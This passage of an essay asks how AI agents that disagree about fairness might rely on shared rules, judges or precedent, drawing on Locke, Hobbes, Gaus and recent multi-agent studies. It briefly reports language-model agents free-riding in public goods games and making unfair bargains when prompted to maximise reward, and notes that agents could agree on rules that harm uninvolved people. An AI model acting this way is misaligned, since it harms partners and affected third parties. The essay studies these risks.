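Other experiments are less encouraging. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had self-interested language-model agents bargain over several resources and write their own contracts. Agents of various sizes did poorly when their positions were asymmetric. This fits the theory's prediction that asymmetric bargaining leaves more room for normative disagreement, but weak negotiating skills could also explain it.

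Agents may also reach similar results in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play the same bargaining game. The two groups earned similar totals but used different strategies and norms of fairness. A company that compared only the totals couldn't tell whether its people and its software would work well together.

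Models differ in how firmly they keep to a norm that lowers their payoff, and the same model may keep to it more firmly in one game than in another. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave models morally framed social dilemmas, such as choosing whether to produce goods in an environmentally friendly way. It paired them with partners that always cooperated, partners that always defected, and other models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted more morally overall than DeepSeek-R1. Those two models behaved consistently in a public goods game but less so in a prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent in the prisoner's dilemma. A partner who had learned what to expect from a model in one game could therefore be wrong about it in the other.

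Gupta (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied groups of language-model agents that harvested a common resource and could monitor and punish one another. The agents had no explicit reward function and learned from the consequences of their actions. Gupta varied how plentiful the resource was and how altruistic the agents were at the start, and found that models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms. Starting with altruistic agents is evidently not enough to make different models behave alike.

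Greater ability doesn't reliably help either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that reason at length before answering free-ride more in public goods games. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same does help them preserve a shared resource better. Such a prompt directs them all to the same feature of the situation without requiring them to agree on a welfare function.

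Instructions can also make agents less fair. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that prompts to maximise reward aggressively are associated with more fairness violations in bargaining, and that further training to maximise reward made the outcomes of one negotiation game lopsided. It concludes that training alone can't reliably make agents follow a norm, and that a separate mechanism should enforce the limits while they negotiate.

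## Can a common rule or judge make up for private disagreement?

Agents who can't agree on what is fair may still agree on who decides. The two farms at the well, for example, could let a neighbour set each farm's share of the water every season. Each farm could keep its own reading of "share fairly", as long as it drew only the amount the neighbour allowed. The two classic arguments for such a judge come from 17th-century England, and they differ over why people need one.

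### Locke and the biased judge

John Locke, in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), argues that people need a judge because they are biased. He imagines people who have no government but share a moral law. Under this law, nobody should harm another's life, health, liberty or possessions, since all are equal. Locke thinks anyone can know this law by using their reason, and that it is possibly plainer than the laws of actual countries. Nobody has authority over anyone else, so everyone may punish those who break the law.

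When people apply the law to their own cases, they favour themselves and their friends, and they punish too harshly when they are angry. They also care too little about wrongs done to strangers. Strong offenders resist, which makes punishing them dangerous. People therefore need a settled law that everyone knows, an impartial judge, and enough power to enforce the judge's sentences. To get these, they hand over their whole power to punish and part of their freedom to act on their own judgment.

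The experiment with the Texas lawsuit supports Locke's view of bias, since pairs who knew their sides before they read the evidence failed to settle far more often. His claim that the moral law is plain is less certain. Locke held that people come to own something by working on it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Farm B dug two thirds of the well, so it could claim 60 of the 90 units. Farm A could reply that 30 units are not enough for six people. Even if neither farm were biased, someone would still have to decide what "enough" means.

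### Hobbes and the missing referee

Disagreement of this kind is central to Thomas Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He observed that one person may call an act cruelty and another call it justice, because these words reflect the speaker's character and interests as well as the act. People therefore can't settle a dispute by reasoning from such words.

Careful thinking doesn't remove the need for a judge either. Hobbes compares moral reasoning to arithmetic, where a correct answer exists but even experts make mistakes, and a majority can't make a wrong total right. If two people get different totals, they have to choose an arbitrator and accept the decision, or they will fight or leave the matter undecided. He likens people who demand "right reason" but accept only their own to a card player who keeps treating his longest suit as trumps.

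The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains how private judgment leads to war. Without a government, people may do whatever they sincerely think necessary to stay alive, and almost anything might seem necessary. Farm A and farm B could each decide that they must seize the well before the other does. Both could still accept Hobbes's basic moral rule, to treat others only as you would have them treat you.

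Locke's judge is useful only if impartial. Hobbes also wanted judges who could set aside fear, anger and love, but by his argument even a mediocre judge ends a dispute if both sides accept the ruling. Hobbes's diagnosis explains more of the evidence, since participants in the 60-country fairness study had nothing to gain and still divided the money differently, and language models with no stake read the same rules differently.

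Hobbes concluded that the final judge must have unlimited authority. If the law bound the sovereign, someone would have to judge whether he had broken it, someone else would have to judge that judge, and so on without end. Locke objected that an absolute monarch is a judge in his own case. He wanted rulers to govern by published laws that applied equally to rich and poor, and he let the people judge whether their rulers had betrayed their trust.

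Both philosophers therefore let private judgment back in. Hobbes's subjects may resist when their lives are in danger, and they owe nothing to a sovereign who fails to protect them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if each subject decides whether that protection is adequate, people may never have left the state of nature.

Hobbes held that law can oblige people to act but not to believe. This is a more useful answer for someone who finds a ruling unacceptable but not dangerous. The people running Farm A can still think it deserves 60 units while it draws 45.

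### Enforcement without a sovereign

Hobbes relied on a sovereign to make people obey. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) criticise other accounts of law for assuming either a government that can impose penalties or people who naturally like to comply. In their model, an institution publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not, but leaves the group's members to punish wrongdoers together.

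Suppose a merchant sells to both farms. Cheating one farm earns him 5, a boycott by one costs him 4, and a boycott by both costs him 8, so only a joint boycott deters him. But farm A objects only to late deliveries and farm B only to short weight. If each boycotts by its own standard, they never boycott together, and the merchant can cheat both.

Now a village elder publishes a list that includes both offences. If the merchant delivers late to farm A, farm B sees nothing wrong with that, and joining the boycott would cost farm B 2 in lost trade. But if farm B keeps buying, farm A will have no reason to help it when the merchant gives short weight, and that help is worth 3. Farm B would therefore join the boycott. The merchant foresees this and delivers on time.

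The farms can disagree about what cheating is, as long as they expect each other to act on the list and the list is clear enough for both to reach the same verdict. The list must also protect each farm whose help is needed, and that protection must be worth more to the farm than what it gives up by helping. Hadfield and Weingast use such requirements to explain why legal rules tend to be general, impersonal and stable, and why courts work in public. A second elder with a different list would bring back the original problem, so one classification has to be final.

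If the list covered only late deliveries, farm B would gain nothing from it and so would keep buying, and farm A would lose its protection too. Each farm has a veto because a boycott needs both. In a village of 100 households where a boycott needs only 70, those 70 could enforce the list even against the other 30, who might find it unacceptable. The model can explain why such a rule lasts, but not why the 30 households ought to obey it.

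### Rules that everyone has reason to accept

The philosopher Gerald Gaus took up that question in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). He thought we can demand obedience to a moral rule only from people who have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. They only have to rank the rule above having no rule on the matter, even if they prefer a different one. Gaus calls a rule eligible if it passes this test for everyone, and then discards any rule that everyone ranks below some other eligible one.

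Gaus's rankings reflect all of a person's values, but water alone is enough to show how the test works. Suppose that without a rule the farms would race to pump and get 20 units each. Shares per farm, per head and by contribution all give each farm at least 30, so all three rules are eligible. If the race would instead leave each farm with 35 units, farm A would prefer no rule to shares by contribution and farm B would prefer no rule to shares per head, so only equal shares per farm would remain eligible.

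When several rules remain, Gaus doesn't expect reasoning to single one out. But if one is already the custom, each farm has reason to follow it, because it's better than no rule and the other farm already follows it.

Someone who would rather have no rule than this one has no such reason, and on Gaus's view the others can't blame them for ignoring it. A few people with unusual standards could therefore leave a group with no eligible rule. Gaus reduces this risk by asking what people would accept after a reasonable amount of reflection, but some might still object after reflecting.

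Gaus's test can also be too permissive when the alternative to a rule is very bad. If a race to pump would leave farm A with only 5 units, the farm would have reason to accept a rule that gave it 10 and farm B 80. That rule would pass the test, though few people would call it fair.

### Let the designer choose the norms

Artificial agents could avoid interpreting values if somebody first turned them into concrete norms. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe two ways for a program to choose these norms in *Value-aligned AI*. For both, a designer supplies the candidate norms, a ranking of the society's values, and a judgment of how each norm affects each value. The designer also specifies which norms contradict or duplicate one another, and the program looks for the best set that contains no such pairs.

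The first method adds up numbers:

score of a norm = sum over all values of (effect on the value × weight of the value)

The score of a set is the sum of its norms' scores. Suppose a village gives health a weight of 10 and convenience a weight of 4. Closing the well every afternoon, so that it can refill, promotes health and scores 10. Three rival norms would permit laundry at two o'clock, garden watering at three and pond filling at four, and each promotes convenience and scores 4. The village can't close the well and also permit these uses, so the program chooses the three permissions, which together score 12.

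Serramia and colleagues think this is the wrong result, because several mediocre norms have outweighed one that serves the most important value. They prefer the second method, which uses rankings instead of weights. Norms that promote more important values rank higher, and the program compares sets by their highest-ranking norms first. This method would close the well, however many conveniences the village lost. It is lexical priority again, with the same drawback as before. A norm that barely helped anyone's health would also outrank all the permissions, unless the designer also labels how strongly each norm promotes a value.

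Serramia and colleagues compare the methods by argument, without an experiment. With either method, the agents no longer need to agree about what health requires, but people can still dispute the designer's choices. A villager who doubts that the well refills in an afternoon would reject the norm, even if everyone put health first.

### Let the agents choose

A designer can't always choose the norms for everyone, such as when robots from several companies work in the same care home. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier propose that such agents work out a code of conduct among themselves. The agents play a series of different games, such as 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They recognise one another from game to game, simulate the consequences of their actions, and propose rules that the others can accept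 or reject. A rule that persists across games becomes part of the code, and agents that have agreed to it don't break it.

Nallur and Collier describe the design but report no results. They acknowledge that the outcome depends partly on how well each agent negotiates. The agents could also settle on a rule that suits them all but harms a resident who had no part in the bargaining.

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, would include the people a system affects as well as its users. They propose negotiations in which each offer specifies a complete system, including its norms and what its agents can do, so someone who dislikes one rule could accept it in return for another. This is also a research proposal without results, and it is meant for people whose demands conflict but whose values are similar.

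Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogues on moral theories*, give a more precise procedure:

1. Start with any set of rules.
2. Let the agents propose alternatives, and calculate what each would be worth to every agent.
3. Use a fixed criterion to choose one, which becomes the current set.
4. Repeat until nobody proposes anything.

In their example, a high earner, a tax evader and a low earner discuss tax policy. The numbers are utilities.

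| Rules | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, severe penalties for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, shorter prison terms for evasion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Amnesty for tax evaders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Maximising the total selects severe penalties, and protecting the worst-off selects shorter prison terms. Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto criterion selects the amnesty. By their own definition, though, all three proposals are Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off. The amnesty is special only because it leaves nobody worse off than under the current rules, which also makes it a good example of how a bad starting point can protect people who profit from it.

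They also state that if the current rules always stay among the options, the dialogue is guaranteed to end with the best of all the rules anyone proposed. This holds when rules are judged by their total value to all agents or by their value to the worst-off agent, but it can fail under the Pareto criterion. Suppose the current rules are worth 0 to one agent and 5 to another, and the agents propose alternatives worth (4, 4) and (5, 0). All three are Pareto-optimal, so the procedure may choose (5, 0). If someone then proposes (3, 3), the procedure may choose that and stop, although (4, 4) would have been better for both.

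Governatori and colleagues don't specify how agents should search for good proposals, and they don't test the procedure. The agents also need to agree on the criterion before they start. The two negotiating systems that disagreed over contracts B and S, because one maximised the sum and the other protected the worst-off, would also disagree about the criterion.

### Decided cases

Even a rule that everyone accepts must cover unforeseen cases. Courts deal with these through precedent. Each decision applies the rule to particular facts, which makes its meaning more definite. Precedent also binds later judges who would have decided differently, so the meaning doesn't change with every new judge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that AI developers can learn from courts how to combine principles with cases.

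Suppose the farms adopt shares per head, and their neighbour rules that a labourer who stays from June to September counts as a person. The next year, a cousin stays at farm A for six weeks. Farm A says the labourer counted because he was living there, while farm B says he counted because he stayed so long. The first ruling excludes some positions, such as counting only family, but it fits both of these. The neighbour has to choose between them on other grounds, such as fairness or convenience. Her reasons, whichever she chooses, will leave less room for argument next time.

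Berlin and Swanda's long definitions, built up ruling by ruling, offer some evidence that shared rulings can reduce disagreement between language models. But the definitions also contained general elements and exclusions, so we can't tell from the test how much the rulings contributed. In a separate test by He and colleagues, prescribing methods of interpretation still left plenty of disagreement.

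### Learning from other people's disapproval

Most people learn how to behave in a new place without reading any rules or rulings. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that a society can function without shared goals because it has ways to prevent and resolve conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. In their theory, a convention is behaviour that people copy mainly because others have done it before. A norm exists when people follow a widespread convention in approving or disapproving of a behaviour.

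People can learn a norm without experiencing disapproval themselves. A newcomer who hears villagers complain about a man who filled his pond in August learns not to do the same, and also learns to complain about people who do. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that established norms therefore tend to last and that newcomers adopt them.

For this to happen, newcomers must recognise disapproval. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She didn't understand their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly. An artificial agent trained in one community could miss such signals in another.

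Conventions that need everyone to play a part also need each person to be very reliable. If ten people each do their part 95% of the time, independently, all ten do so only about 60% of the time.

A compromise can also stay hidden because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, people usually mention only the option they like best. At the well, a newcomer would hear farm A praise shares per head and farm B praise shares by contribution. She might never learn that both farms rank equal shares per farm second, so she might adopt one of the extremes. Gaus's test would reveal the compromise because it covers every option that people would accept.

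### When the common rule is wrong

A common rule can outlast the reasons for it. Suppose the neighbour awards farm A 60 units and farm B 30 because A has six people and B has three, and then three people leave farm A. Farm A now has 20 units per person and farm B has 10. If farm B takes 45, it follows the neighbour's original reasoning but breaks her ruling, and farm A may conclude that rulings no longer count. Similarly, in Leibo and colleagues' theory, one person who departs from a norm can disrupt the old pattern, but it takes many people acting together to establish a new one.

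Courts can allow for change by letting judges overrule precedents, but then judges have to agree on when to do so. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the US Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, in which the majority called following precedent a norm but "not an inexorable command". The dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning that norm.

An unjust rule can be as stable as a fair one. If 70 households are enough to enforce a list, the list can last without protecting the other 30. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions can stabilise bad behaviour.

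The hardest case is a party that rejects the judge. If farm B thinks the neighbour favours farm A, a second judge may only give the farms someone else to argue about. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a ruling doesn't need a higher judge behind it if enough people expect one another to follow it. This could stop Hobbes's endless series of judges without giving anyone unlimited power, but it makes the judge's authority fragile. If each farm suspects that the other will ignore the next ruling, both have reason to start pumping early, even if the ruling would have been fair.

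Locke thought such breakdowns would be rare, because people put up with many mistakes before they turn against their rulers. Artificial agents will tolerate mistakes in this way only if someone designs them to. An agent that checked every ruling against its own reading of fairness would reject the first one it thought wrong. Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive agents are more tolerant, since each accepts several standards of fairness, but stubborn partners can exploit them.
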